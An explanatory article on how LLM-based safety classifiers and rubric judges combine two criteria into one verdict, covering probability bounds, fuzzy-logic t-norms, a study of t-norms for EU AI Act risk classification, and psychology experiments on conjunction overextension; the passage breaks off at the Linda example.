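# How LLM Classifiers Combine Two Criteria in One Decision, and How the Combination Fails

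## What does it mean to apply two criteria in one decision?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes. Companies that run chatbots and online platforms use safety classifiers to decide whether a user's prompt or a model's response falls under a safety policy. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, now do much of this sorting. Many policies have more than one condition. One rule might cover text that concerns weapons and gives usable instructions, while another might cover text that concerns weapons and is not part of a story. Each condition is called a criterion, and the requirement that both criteria hold is called their conjunction.

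A classifier can judge two criteria separately or answer a single question about whether an item meets both, and the answers are not always consistent. A model sometimes accepts an item as meeting both criteria even though it rejects the same item on each criterion alone. The psychologist James Hampton found that people do this too, in experiments in the 1980s.

### From text to score to verdict

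The safety classifier in *Granite Guardian* (2024) has a common design. Its prompt contains the message, a written definition of one risk, and an instruction to answer Yes or No. The first token (a word or piece of a word) that the model generates is the label, and the probability of Yes is a score between 0 and 1. Whoever deploys the classifier picks a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the answer counts as yes and the classifier admits the message. An admitted message is blocked if the question was whether it contains the risk, and allowed if the question was whether it qualifies for an exemption.

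Many systems set the threshold at 0.5, but other values are possible. The guard in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), built for Bangla-language models, refuses prompts with an unsafe score of 0.43 or higher, sends uncertain ones to review and allows the rest. A second profile lowers the threshold to 0.35 to catch more unsafe prompts. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two thresholds for each classifier. The first is chosen for the best overall balance between catching harmful items and passing harmless ones. The second is set at the lowest score of any known harmful item, so that none scores below it, however many false alarms result.

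Some classifiers need more than a threshold. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard that scores a chatbot's response token by token as the chatbot writes it. A single threshold would flag every isolated spike, so the guard flags a response after one very high score or two high scores in a row, and the flag then stays on. Tuning a threshold also requires scores that are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that reasons before it answers and found that 99.8 per cent of its scores were zero or one, which made its threshold impossible to tune. When limited to one false alarm per hundred harmless items, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful items it catches).

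An LLM judge is a language model that grades or labels text against stated criteria, such as whether an essay has a clear thesis. Every LLM judge tested in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) returned a verdict and an explanation but no probability. An operator using such a judge can detect a contradiction between its answers to two criteria asked separately and its answer to both asked together only by comparing the verdicts, and has no score to check for near misses.

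Decision models, by contrast, return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no text. The best-known is Jev, which TypeSafe released in early access on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). Perplexity's Decider, an open-weight model, takes requests in the same format. Jev's yes/no question type, which TypeSafe calls a Noul, returns the probability of yes. Its Choice type returns a probability distribution over named options, and its Score type returns one over ordered levels.

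Choice and Score also return a "confidence", which is easy to misread as a probability. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for a Choice with n options as (n × p − 1) / (n − 1), where p is the highest returned probability. Confidence is 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when one option is certain. With two options, a probability of 0.55 becomes a confidence of 0.10, and a developer who requires a confidence of at least 0.5 is requiring a probability of at least 0.75.

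### Three ways to reach a joint verdict

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a text concerns weapons and is framed as fiction.

The simplest way to apply two criteria is to ask the model a compound question, such as "Does this text concern weapons and present itself as fiction?" The model returns one number, the joint score, and one threshold turns it into a verdict. Because the model combines the criteria itself, the operator can't see which one determined the answer.

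The operator can instead ask about weapons and about fiction in separate questions and combine the two component scores with a fixed rule in code. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail built this way. For each policy-relevant statement, such as "the user request is harmful", a language model supplies the probabilities of True and False as its next token, and the software rescales them to sum to one. The results go to ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules with uncertain facts. One rule might be that a response is unsafe when the request is harmful and the response contains harmful instructions. ProbLog applies the "and", so the language model doesn't have to interpret it. If the probability of any such rule exceeds 0.5, the system refuses or rewrites the response.

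Fixed rules for "or" are just as common. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) scored responses with ShieldGemma, a safety classifier that gives a separate probability for each type of harm, kept the highest probability and called the response unsafe if it exceeded 0.5. The equivalent rule for "and" keeps the lowest. If all criteria share a threshold, this is the same as requiring a yes on each one. Multiplying the scores is stricter. For example, 0.60 and 0.70 each pass a threshold of 0.5, but their product, 0.42, does not.

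The remaining option is to send all the criteria in one request, get a separate verdict on each, and combine the verdicts in code as before. Decision models are designed to work this way. AI Engineer describes Jev as evaluating each question in a request independently and in parallel. When an LLM judge reads a whole rubric at once, its judgment on one criterion can influence its judgment on another. For this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch, who ran their LLM judges both ways, treated the one-criterion-at-a-time runs as primary. Even decision models need to be checked for independence. In *JevBench*, Feng (2026) kept a question fixed and changed the other questions in the request in various ways. Of 21 openly released models, 19 kept their answers in every test and two did not.

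### A worked example

Suppose a classifier uses a threshold of 0.5 for every question. It scores a hypothetical item at 0.45 for "concerns weapons", 0.40 for "is framed as fiction" and 0.55 for the compound question of whether both are true. The classifier accepts the item on the compound question, even though it rejects it on each criterion alone. Any sensible fixed rule for "and" would also reject the item, since the lower of the two separate scores is 0.40 and their product is 0.18.

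A classifier that gives a text a probability of 0.45 of concerning weapons and 0.55 of being a weapons story is inconsistent, whatever the text contains. Every weapons story concerns weapons, so a text cannot be more likely to be a weapons story than to concern weapons. The probability of "weapons" is the sum of the probabilities of weapons fiction and weapons non-fiction, so weapons non-fiction would have a probability of minus 0.10. Under the conjunction rule, a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. A joint score or verdict more favourable than the rule permits is a conjunction failure.

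Hampton's terms, which *Conjunction and Negation of Natural Concepts* (2014) defines formally, grade these failures by size. An overextension is a joint score above the lower component score. It is single if the joint score is no higher than the higher component score, and double if the joint score exceeds both. The made-up item is a double overextension, with a joint score 0.15 above the fiction score and 0.10 above the weapons score. Feng gives a milder example, a single overextension of 0.06, with component scores of 0.60 and 0.70 and a joint score of 0.66. At a threshold of 0.5, nobody would notice it because all three answers are yes.

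A joint score can also be too low. Suppose the classifier gives 0.90 for weapons, 0.80 for fiction and 0.45 for both. The chance that the text is not about weapons is 0.10, and the chance that it is not fiction is 0.20. The chance that it misses at least one criterion is therefore at most 0.30, so the joint score should be at least 0.70. *Quantum Structure in Cognition* (2008) tests for this by subtracting both component scores from 1 and adding the joint score. The result must not be negative, but here it is −0.25. Three scores can come from one probability model only if they pass this test and show no overextension. The lowest and highest joint scores that meet both conditions are the Fréchet bounds.

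Turning scores into verdicts with thresholds makes both failures harder to detect. If all the questions share a threshold, a joint yes with at least one component no always breaks the conjunction rule. Two component yeses with a joint no may be consistent, because component scores of 0.60 and 0.60 allow a joint score as low as 0.20. An audit of verdicts alone can therefore detect overextension when the threshold falls between a component score and the joint score, but it cannot determine whether a low joint score is too low for its component scores. If the operator has set a stricter threshold for fiction than for the compound question, a no to fiction with a yes to both no longer proves that the scores are faulty.

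### Which mistake lets harm through?

Policies combine two criteria in two main ways. Some block text when A and B both hold, such as weapons content with usable instructions. Others block A unless B holds, such as weapons content unless it is fiction, which amounts to "A and not B". Such exemptions are common. *SafeHarbor* (2026), on guardrails for AI agents, has a language model write them. The model receives harmful and benign queries on the same topic and must write a rule that prohibits the harmful ones and explicitly exempts the benign ones. In one case, a request containing the alarming keywords "SSH" and "backup" passes because it matches an exemption for making a backup copy. *AdaGuard* (2026) grades guards on how well they understand a policy, and 30 per cent of that grade depends on how they handle exceptions such as "except for academic context".

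Chatterji and colleagues treat detecting unsafe behaviour as the positive result, so missing harm is a false negative and refusing a harmless request is a false positive. They consider false negatives more serious. Whether a mistake about a criterion causes a false negative or a false positive depends on the structure of the policy.

| Policy | Wrong yes on A | Wrong no on A | Wrong yes on B | Wrong no on B |
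|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if A and B | can block harmless text | can let harm through | can block harmless text | can let harm through |
| Block if A and not B | can block harmless text | can let harm through | can let harm through | can block harmless text |

The columns for B reverse depending on whether the policy blocks or exempts weapons fiction. A classifier that labels text as fiction too readily blocks too much under a policy that blocks weapons fiction, such as one for a children's reading site, and too little under a policy that exempts it.

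The same reversal applies to the compound question. On the children's site, the made-up item with scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.55 passes if the operator asks separate questions but is blocked if the operator asks the compound question. In a fiction-writing tool that accepts only weapons fiction, the compound question lets the item in even though it failed both separate checks. Under "block weapons content unless it is fiction", the item passes either way. With separate questions, it isn't classified as weapons content, and with the compound question, the fiction exemption applies.

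An exemption policy can fail even with a single overextension. Suppose a text scores 0.80 for weapons, 0.40 for fiction and 0.55 on the compound question. Separate questions give "weapons, not fiction", and the policy blocks the text. If the operator instead asks "is this weapons content framed as fiction?" and allows whatever gets a yes, the text goes through. An audit of exemptions that looks only for double overextension would therefore miss a good part of the risk. An operator could also ask about the blocking condition directly, "weapons content that is not fiction", in which case a joint score that is too high blocks harmless stories.

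### Incoherent, wrong or miscalibrated

The three scores of the made-up item are incoherent because they contradict one another, which can be detected without reading the text. An answer is inaccurate, by contrast, when it doesn't match the correct label. If the text is a scene from a thriller about a gunsmith, the compound question gave the right verdict and both separate questions gave the wrong one. If the text is a cake recipe, the compound question gave the wrong verdict. When verdicts are incoherent, at least one of them must be wrong, but the incoherence alone isn't enough to identify which.

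*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) points out that a model may give coherent probabilities, meaning ones that are consistent with each other, and still repeatedly choose the wrong label. Feng included a dummy model that ignores the text and spreads its probability evenly over the permitted answers. It scored 89.4 out of 100 for coherence, higher than all 21 real models, but its accuracy was 39.8 per cent, the level of guessing.

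Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, could measure both whether a model's answers agree with each other and how close they are to the truth, because they built small artificial populations in which counting gives the exact probability of every event. For one event with a true probability of 0.694, Jev returned 0.84 to a yes/no question and 0.97 when the same event was one of two options. They assign a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and 0.10 to deferring the decision, so answering is worthwhile only at a probability of 0.90 or above. The 0.84 therefore leads to a deferral, while the 0.97 leads to a yes with an expected loss of 0.306, about three times the loss from deferring. Had Jev returned 0.97 both times, its answers would have agreed but been further from the truth. Over 1,000 populations, changing the question form changed the action in 32.8 per cent of cases.

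Calibration is a property of groups of predictions and, as Imperatrice and colleagues note, guarantees nothing about an individual one. TypeSafe, for example, says it aims for Jev's answers with a probability of 80 per cent to be correct about 80 per cent of the time. Calibration also differs from skill at classification. In the tests reported in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the safety classifiers Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at telling safe from unsafe text, but their confidence estimates were less reliable than those of LLaDA-Guard, the best-calibrated guard in the comparison.

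A classifier can be well calibrated on every question and still give incoherent answers about a single item. Of all the texts that receive 0.45 on the weapons question, the correct answer may be yes for exactly 45%, and of all the texts that receive 0.55 on the compound question, it may be yes for exactly 55%. These are different sets of texts, and the made-up item belongs to both. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) show the same problem with a statement and its negation, which matters for any policy that contains a "not". They asked the language model Qwen3.8-27B about 480 such pairs and read its answers from the probabilities of its first token. In 196 pairs, the model rejected both the statement and its negation. A calibration test that uses only one of the two question forms cannot detect this, and TypeSafe itself warns that Jev's answers to separately asked questions need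 not be consistent in this way.

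## What joint score do logic and probability allow?

A text may or may not concern weapons, and it may or may not be fiction, so there are four possible combinations. Let a be the probability that it concerns weapons, b the probability that it is fiction, and x the probability that it is both. Subtraction gives the other three:

| | Fiction | Not fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | x | a − x |
| Not weapons | b − x | 1 − a − b + x |

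None of the four can be negative. The top row therefore keeps x between 0 and a. The bottom row keeps it at or below b and at or above a + b − 1. Together these limits are the Fréchet bounds, which carry the name of the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ x ≤ min(a, b)

The bounds can't be any tighter, because every x between them gives four non-negative numbers that add up to 1, which is all a probability model of two criteria requires.

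*Quantum Structure in Cognition* calls three scores "classical" when they respect these bounds, that is, when joint score ≤ a, joint score ≤ b, and a + b − joint score ≤ 1. Each inequality keeps one cell of the table from going negative. The made-up item from the previous section, with component scores of 0.45 and 0.40 and a joint score of 0.55, breaks the first two. It implies a probability of −0.10 for weapons non-fiction and −0.15 for fiction that does not concern weapons. A single overextension makes one cell negative, and a double overextension makes two. A joint score that is too low makes the "neither" cell negative.

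For component scores of 0.45 and 0.40, the bounds on the joint score are 0 and 0.40. For 0.60 and 0.70, they are 0.30 and 0.60. The distance between the bounds is the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b, so the range is narrow when either score is near 0 or 1 and wide when both are near 0.5. If all three verdicts use a threshold of 0.5, two component yeses guarantee a joint yes only if the component scores add up to at least 1.5.

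Feng gives the bounds for longer lists of criteria. The upper bound is still the lowest component score. For n criteria, the lower bound is the sum of the scores minus (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative. Five criteria at 0.90 each allow a joint probability anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90. With ten criteria, the lower bound is 0, so an item can score 0.90 on every criterion and still have no chance of meeting all ten.

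With two criteria, another check is that the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A or B" must equal the probability of A plus that of B. For the made-up item, the probability of "weapons or fiction" would have to be 0.30, which is lower than the probability of either one. This identity also explains the lower bound, because the probability of "A or B" can't exceed 1. With three or more criteria, no such identity links "all of these" to "any of these", so Feng tests the upper and lower bounds of each separately.

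### Why two scores do not fix the third

Suppose a collection of 100 texts has 45 that concern weapons and 40 that are fiction. If all the fiction consists of war novels, 40 texts meet both criteria. If the weapons texts are all army manuals and the fiction is all romance, no text meets both. If fiction is as common among the weapons texts as in the whole collection, 40 per cent of the 45 weapons texts, or 18, meet both.

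The joint probability is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. The two component scores give the probability of A but not the probability of B given A. Multiplying the scores therefore assumes that the criteria are independent, meaning that B is as probable when A holds as it is overall. The figure of 18 texts in the example comes from this multiplication, 0.45 × 0.40.

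For a single text, the joint probability depends on how the doubts about the two criteria are connected. Suppose a classifier judges whether a short excerpt is fiction and whether it concerns weapons. If the excerpt could come from a war novel or a gardening handbook, the criteria either both hold or both fail, so the joint probability is close to the lower component score. If it could come from an army manual or a romance, exactly one criterion holds, so the joint probability is 0. Multiplying the component scores gives the wrong result in both cases. The error shrinks as the answers become clearer. When a text is fiction with probability 0.99 and concerns weapons with probability 0.45, the joint probability must lie between 0.44 and 0.45, so wrongly assuming independence produces an error of less than 0.01.

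A compound question could therefore, in principle, be more informative than any formula, because a model that reads the text may pick up how the criteria are related. Checking whether the model's joint scores are calibrated, meaning right on average, requires examples labelled for whether both criteria hold together.

### Rules that cannot overextend

Fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, has a family of functions that compute "and" from two numbers alone. Klement, Mesiar and Pap (2004), in *Triangular norms. Position paper I*, define a triangular norm, or t-norm, as a function T that takes two numbers between 0 and 1, returns a third, and meets four conditions:

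- T(a, b) = T(b, a), so the order of the criteria makes no difference.
- T(a, T(b, c)) = T(T(a, b), c), so with three criteria the grouping makes no difference.
- If b ≤ c, then T(a, b) ≤ T(a, c), so raising a component score never lowers the result.
- T(a, 1) = a, so a criterion that the item fully meets leaves the other score as it was.

No function that meets these conditions can return more than the lower of its two inputs. Since b is at most 1, the third condition gives T(a, b) ≤ T(a, 1), and the fourth gives T(a, 1) = a, so the result is at most a. The first condition lets us swap the two scores, so the same argument shows that the result is also at most b. An operator who combines component scores in code with any t-norm will therefore never see an overextension, single or double, although the component scores themselves may be wrong.

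Three t-norms matter most in practice. The minimum rule, or Gödel rule, returns the lower score. The product rule multiplies the scores. The Łukasiewicz rule adds the scores and subtracts 1, or returns 0 if the result would be negative.

The Łukasiewicz rule never gives more than the product, and the product never gives more than the minimum. The product can't exceed the minimum because multiplying a score by a number no greater than 1 can't raise it. The Łukasiewicz rule can't exceed the product because (1 − a) × (1 − b) is never negative, and expanding and rearranging this gives a × b ≥ a + b − 1.

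In probability terms, the Łukasiewicz rule is the lower Fréchet bound, the minimum is the upper bound, and the product is the joint probability under independence. All t-norms avoid overextension, but some can give a joint score far below the lower bound. Klement and colleagues describe the smallest t-norm, the drastic product, which returns 0 unless one of the scores is exactly 1. For 0.90 and 0.80 it gives 0, although the joint probability must be at least 0.70.

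The three rules also differ when criteria overlap. Klement and colleagues note that the minimum is the only t-norm for which T(a, a) = a at every value of a. If an operator asks the same question twice in different words and gets 0.60 both times, the minimum gives 0.60, the product 0.36 and the Łukasiewicz rule 0.20. The minimum is correct here, because the probability of "A and A" is the probability of A. Real policies often come close to this, for instance when one criterion is "concerns weapons" and another is "concerns firearms".

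The gap between the rules widens as a policy adds criteria. For five criteria at 0.90, the minimum is still 0.90, while the product is 0.59 and the Łukasiewicz rule gives 0.50. With seven such criteria, the product drops to 0.48, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects an item that scores 0.90 on every criterion.

### What averaging can and cannot do

Many scoring systems average their criteria, but a mean is not a t-norm because it breaks the fourth condition. A t-norm must return 0.40 for scores of 0.40 and 1, but their arithmetic mean is 0.70 and their geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 0.63. The table applies every rule to three pairs of scores.

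| Rule | Formula | 0.45 and 0.40 | 0.60 and 0.70 | 0.95 and 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (Gödel) | min(a, b) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Product | a × b | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Arithmetic mean | (a + b) / 2 | 0.425 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Geometric mean | √(a × b) | 0.424 | 0.648 | 0.377 |

Any mean of two scores lies between them. If a is the lower score and b the higher, then (a + b) / 2 is at least (a + a) / 2, which is a, and at most (b + b) / 2, which is b. The same substitution works for the geometric mean and for weighted means.

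If the two scores differ, both means in the table are above the lower score, which makes them single overextensions. The arithmetic mean exceeds the lower score by half the gap between the two. For scores of 0.45 and 0.40, the excess is a harmless 0.025. But a text that scores 0.95 for "weapons" and 0.15 for "fiction" gets 0.55 for "weapons and fiction", an excess of 0.40, and passes a threshold of 0.5 even though it almost certainly isn't fiction. The geometric mean is more sensitive to a very low score and puts the same text below the threshold.

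Averaging can't produce a double overextension, because a mean never exceeds the higher score. So under one shared threshold, averaging can't admit an item that both criteria reject. The made-up item's joint score of 0.55 is higher than any average of 0.45 and 0.40, so a classifier that returns these three scores is doing something other than averaging its answers to the separate questions. Psychologists have offered averaging as one explanation for human overextension, and the same limit applies there.

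The guarantee no longer holds when thresholds differ. Suppose an operator requires 0.50 for weapons, 0.90 for fiction and 0.50 for the combined score. A text with scores of 0.45 and 0.80 fails both separate checks but passes the combined check, because its mean is 0.625. Even the minimum can admit a text that fails both separate checks. If the thresholds are 0.60 and 0.90 for the components and 0.50 for the combination, a text with scores of 0.55 and 0.80 fails both separate checks but passes the combined check, because its minimum is 0.55.

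Adding a criterion can raise the combined score under a mean but never under a t-norm. If the operator adds "is written in English" to the made-up item and the classifier returns 0.95 for it, the arithmetic mean rises from 0.425 to 0.60, and the item passes although it still fails two of the three criteria.

### How far, or how likely?

The scores so far have been probabilities, but t-norms come from fuzzy logic, where scores are degrees of truth. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, 0 means totally false, 1 means totally true, and intermediate values are for vague statements such as "Petr is tall".

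A memoir with invented dialogue might be fiction to degree 0.5. A reader who knows exactly which lines the writer invented would still give it 0.5, because the score doesn't come from missing information. A text in the style of a news report might be fiction with probability 0.5 because it could be either a real report or a short story. Once somebody finds the source, that probability moves to 0 or 1. A classifier may return 0.5 for both texts, and the operator can't tell from the number alone whether it is a degree or a probability.

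The distinction matters for "and" because mainstream fuzzy logic is truth-functional, which means the degrees of the parts determine the degree of the whole. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says this is where fuzzy logic differs from probability theory, in which the parts do not determine the whole. The entry also describes a way to connect the two by adding "probably" to an ordinary statement. The new statement's degree of truth is the original statement's probability. "Probably about weapons, and probably fiction" combines two such degrees, and the minimum rule gives it 0.40 for the made-up item. It is often confused with "probably weapons fiction", which needs the joint probability, and a t-norm gives only a guess at that probability.

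Which t-norm suits degrees of truth depends on what produces the degrees. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes one answer in terms of voting. Suppose 100 annotators read a text, 45 accept that it concerns weapons and 40 accept that it is fiction. If nothing more is known, these proportions behave like probabilities, and anywhere from none to 40 of the annotators may accept both statements. But suppose the annotators differ only in how sceptical they are, and each is equally sceptical of every statement. Then the 40 who accept "fiction" are the 40 least sceptical, so they are all among the 45 who accept "weapons". Exactly 40 accept both, which is the smaller of the two counts, as the minimum t-norm gives. This argument for the minimum fails if some annotators are strict about weapons and lenient about fiction.

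Robin Giles gave another answer in the 1970s with a betting game in which a player who asserts a statement pays a dollar if a test refutes it. A statement with a truth value of 0.45 then has an expected loss of 0.55, and one with a truth value of 0.40 has an expected loss of 0.60. For one kind of "and", the opponent picks which of the two statements the player must defend. A clever opponent picks the riskier one, so the expected loss is 0.60 and the value of the conjunction is 0.40, as under the minimum rule. For another kind, the player must defend both statements, with the total loss capped at a dollar. The two expected losses add up to more than the cap, so the value is 0, as under the Łukasiewicz rule. The minimum rule therefore suits a policy in which only the weakest criterion counts, and the Łukasiewicz rule suits one in which shortfalls add up.

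When the scores are probabilities, the right rule for combining them depends on how much the criteria overlap. The minimum is right when every case that meets the less probable criterion also meets the more probable one. The product is right when the criteria are independent. The Łukasiewicz rule is right when the criteria overlap as little as their probabilities permit.

An operator who knows none of this can still choose a rule by deciding which mistake is worse. If the component scores are accurate, the minimum reaches the threshold whenever the true joint probability could reach it, and the Łukasiewicz rule reaches it only when the true joint probability is certain to. The minimum is therefore the cautious choice when the system blocks texts that meet both criteria, and the Łukasiewicz rule is the cautious choice when the system lets texts through because they meet both.

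Policies with an exemption work the same way once the "not" has its own score. The text from the previous section scored 0.80 for weapons and 0.40 for fiction, so the probability of "not fiction" is 0.60. Under the policy "block weapons content unless it is fiction", the joint score is the probability that the text is weapons content and not fiction, which lies between 0.40 and 0.60. At a threshold of 0.5, the text is blocked under the minimum rule (0.60) but allowed under the product rule (0.48) and the Łukasiewicz rule (0.40). An operator who multiplies scores because it looks more rigorous would in this case get a more permissive policy than one who takes the minimum.

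### A test on the EU AI Act

There is little evidence on how much the choice of t-norm matters in a real classification task. *T-Norm Operators for EU AI Act Compliance Classification* (Laabs, 2026) compared the minimum, product and Łukasiewicz rules on the European Union's AI regulation, which sorts AI systems into risk categories with different obligations. Laabs wrote 14 provisions as conjunctions. For example, a system is high-risk under the employment provision if it operates in an employment context, deals with recruitment or promotion, and makes automated decisions. Each condition has a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a provision applies if the combined score exceeds 0.5. If several provisions apply, the system is placed in the most serious of their categories (prohibited, then high risk, then limited risk). If none applies, the system is minimal risk.

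The benchmark has 1,035 descriptions of AI systems: 630 clear cases, 325 "marginal" ones with at least one middling or low condition score, and 80 "borderline" ones on which experts could reasonably disagree. Laabs ran the same classifier on all of them three times, changing only the rule for "and".

| Rule | Accuracy | False negatives | False positives | Clear | Marginal | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
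| Łukasiewicz | 78.5% | 223 | 0 | 96.3% | 56.9% | 25.0% |
| Product | 81.2% | 195 | 0 | 99.5% | 56.9% | 35.0% |
| Minimum | 84.5% | 152 | 8 | 100.0% | 54.5% | 85.0% |

The minimum did best overall, mostly because of the borderline cases, but it was the only rule to produce false positives. One borderline case is a traffic management system with an emergency override, which is labeled high risk. It scores 0.93 for critical infrastructure, 0.88 for being a safety component and 0.61 for autonomous decisions. The minimum is 0.61, which classifies the system correctly. The Łukasiewicz rule gives 0.42 and the product is 0.499, so both miss the 0.5 threshold, the product only barely.

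The minimum is never lower than the Łukasiewicz or product score, so any provision that applies under either of those rules also applies under the minimum. A system that the minimum places in too low a category will therefore be placed too low by the other two rules as well. Such systems make up 152 of the 223 false negatives under the Łukasiewicz rule, so a better choice of t-norm could correct the classification of at most 71 systems, about 7 per cent of the benchmark. Laabs likewise concludes that gaps in the written provisions matter more than the choice of t-norm. Many of the missed systems only advise a human who makes the decision, so they score low for automated decisions, whereas the label reflects a broader judgment about the risk. That diagnosis seems to come from an earlier version of the benchmark with 73 cases, since the accompanying error counts fit that number.

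Using a threshold of 0.5 for all three rules makes the comparison hard to interpret, because it tests three levels of strictness as much as three kinds of "and". If three conditions have equal scores, each must exceed 0.50 under the minimum rule, about 0.79 under the product rule and about 0.83 under the Łukasiewicz rule. A product rule with a threshold of 0.49 would have classified the traffic system correctly. Laabs planned to vary the threshold but reports no results for this.

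The labels are a bigger weakness. Laabs, an engineer with a certification in the Act, assigned them without independent legal review, and the condition scores are curated values, not the output of a model that had read real documentation. If the person who sets the labels tends to call a system high-risk whenever every condition seems more likely than not, the minimum rule will match the labels best because it decides the same way. All the pairwise differences are statistically significant, but significance can't correct for bias in the labels. Laabs also counts 46 cases in which exactly one of the product and minimum rules was right, while the error totals imply 51. The difference between the two rules would be significant with either number.

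Laabs argues that the choice of rule is a legal question. A lawyer should decide whether a provision requires strong joint confirmation of all its conditions, which points to the Łukasiewicz or product rule, or only that each condition reaches a reasonable level, which points to the minimum. Since provisions may differ, Laabs proposes that lawyers annotate each one and that the classifier vary its rule accordingly. The study does not test this proposal.

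The argument is only partly convincing. Laabs insists that the scores express uncertainty about facts and that no system partly satisfies a legal norm. If so, the traffic system's three scores allow a joint probability anywhere from 0.42 to 0.61, depending on how the facts are connected, for instance on whether evidence that the system is a safety component is also evidence that it acts autonomously. The law can settle whether each condition must meet the standard of proof separately or the whole combination must meet it, but no interpretation of the statute can settle how the facts are connected. Applying a shared threshold to the minimum score amounts to requiring each condition to meet the standard separately.

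One of Laabs's own examples also fits poorly with the claim about uncertainty. An exam-monitoring system scores 0.58 for determining access to education because its warnings influence grades that a human formally assigns. Laabs considers this moderate score legally sufficient. The example leaves no doubt about what the system does, so the 0.58 seems to measure how far the system determines access. That would make it a degree of truth, and the argument for the minimum depends on reading it that way.

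## Why do people accept an item as both when they reject it as each?

In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith used pet fish to argue against the minimum rule. According to prototype theory, people judge whether something is a pet or a fish by how closely it resembles a typical one. Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, gives cats and dogs as typical pets, and cod and trout as typical fish. A guppy has little in common with any of them, yet it is a very typical pet fish. If "pet fish" means "pet and fish", this can't happen under the minimum rule, any other t-norm, or averaging.

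One reply is that typicality is different from membership. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but everybody agrees that both are birds. Likewise, a guppy is an atypical fish but still fully a fish, and a guppy kept in somebody's living room is fully a pet. Its degree of membership is 1 in both categories, so the minimum is also 1 and the example doesn't contradict the rule.

Hampton, in *Conceptual Combinations and Fuzzy Logic*, accepts the distinction between typicality and membership but derives both from similarity to the prototype. Typicality keeps rising with similarity. Membership stays at 0 up to a certain similarity, then climbs to 1 and stays there. If he is right, whatever disturbs typicality could also disturb membership in borderline cases. Asking people for a plain yes or no would test this.

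### Sports which are games

In experiments published in 1988, Hampton gave 36 people a list of 43 recreational activities, some sports, some games, some both and some neither. Each person judged whether each activity was a sport and whether it was a game. Four weeks later the same people judged which activities were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports".

People still put 25 per cent of the activities they had called games but not sports into the category "sport which is also a game". They did the same with 54 per cent of the activities they had called sports but not games. Chess is the usual example, since some people who deny that it is a sport still put it in this category.

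People were bound to be somewhat inconsistent after four weeks, but random changes of mind should also have made them reject the conjunction for activities they had placed in both categories. That happened only 11 per cent of the time. Hampton also tested whether people were saying yes just to balance their yes and no answers. He added items that raised the expected share of yes answers from 25 to 50 per cent, and people overextended the original items as often as before.

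A final experiment covered six other pairs of categories, including weapons and tools. Aerts, Aerts and Gabora (2008), in *Experimental Evidence for Quantum Structure in Cognition*, reprint the results as membership weights, the share of participants who accepted each item:

| Item | Weapon | Tool | Weapon and tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Spear | 1.000 | 0.275 | 0.718 |
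| Club | 1.000 | 0.359 | 0.775 |
| Rifle | 1.000 | 0.350 | 0.500 |
| Screwdriver | 0.300 | 1.000 | 0.625 |
| Chisel | 0.400 | 0.975 | 0.641 |
| Hammer | 0.575 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| Razor | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.825 |

Of the 16 items for this pair, 14 are overextended. The exceptions are the toothbrush, which nobody called a weapon, and the knife. For six items, among them the spear and the screwdriver, most people rejected one category and most people accepted the conjunction.

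Double overextension is much rarer, occurring in five of the 96 items across the six pairs: the razor, a television (furniture and household appliance), mint (food and plant), a tree house (building and dwelling) and a liner (machine and vehicle). The scores move in steps of about 0.025, which suggests around 40 judges per question, so the score for both categories exceeds the higher component score by three answers at most. All five items also have component scores above one half. No item in this data matches the made-up item from the first section, because none was rejected by most people on each category and accepted by most people on both.

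### Dwellings that are not buildings

Negation produces larger failures. *Conceptual combination* (Hampton, 1997) compared phrases such as "tools which are also weapons" with "tools which are not weapons". The second phrase has the same "A and not B" form as an exemption policy. In one group, 74 per cent called a tree house a dwelling. In a second group, 20 per cent said it was not a building. In a third, everybody called it a dwelling that is not a building.

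The conjunction rule allows at most 20 per cent here, and the joint score is 26 points above the higher component score. Hampton found many more double overextensions with negated phrases than he had in 1988. The shares for "A that is B" and "A that is not B" should also add up to the share for A, but they sometimes added up to well over 1. Similarly, few people call a horse a vehicle, but many call it a vehicle that is not a machine.

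*Conjunction and Negation of Natural Concepts* adds four more pairs, with 24 items each. Eighty people judged the separate categories, including the negated one, and 40 judged the conjunctions. A prize bull scored 0.13 for "pet", 0.26 for "not a farmyard animal" and 0.275 for the conjunction. An olive scored 0.53 for "fruit", 0.63 for "vegetable" and 0.65 for "fruits and vegetables". Both are double overextensions, but they are much weaker evidence than the tree house because each conjunction score exceeds the higher component score by less than one answer out of 40.

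### What Linda adds

The best-known conjunction failure comes from a 1983 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read about a woman named Linda, who had been a radical in college, and most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first description cannot be more likely than the second.

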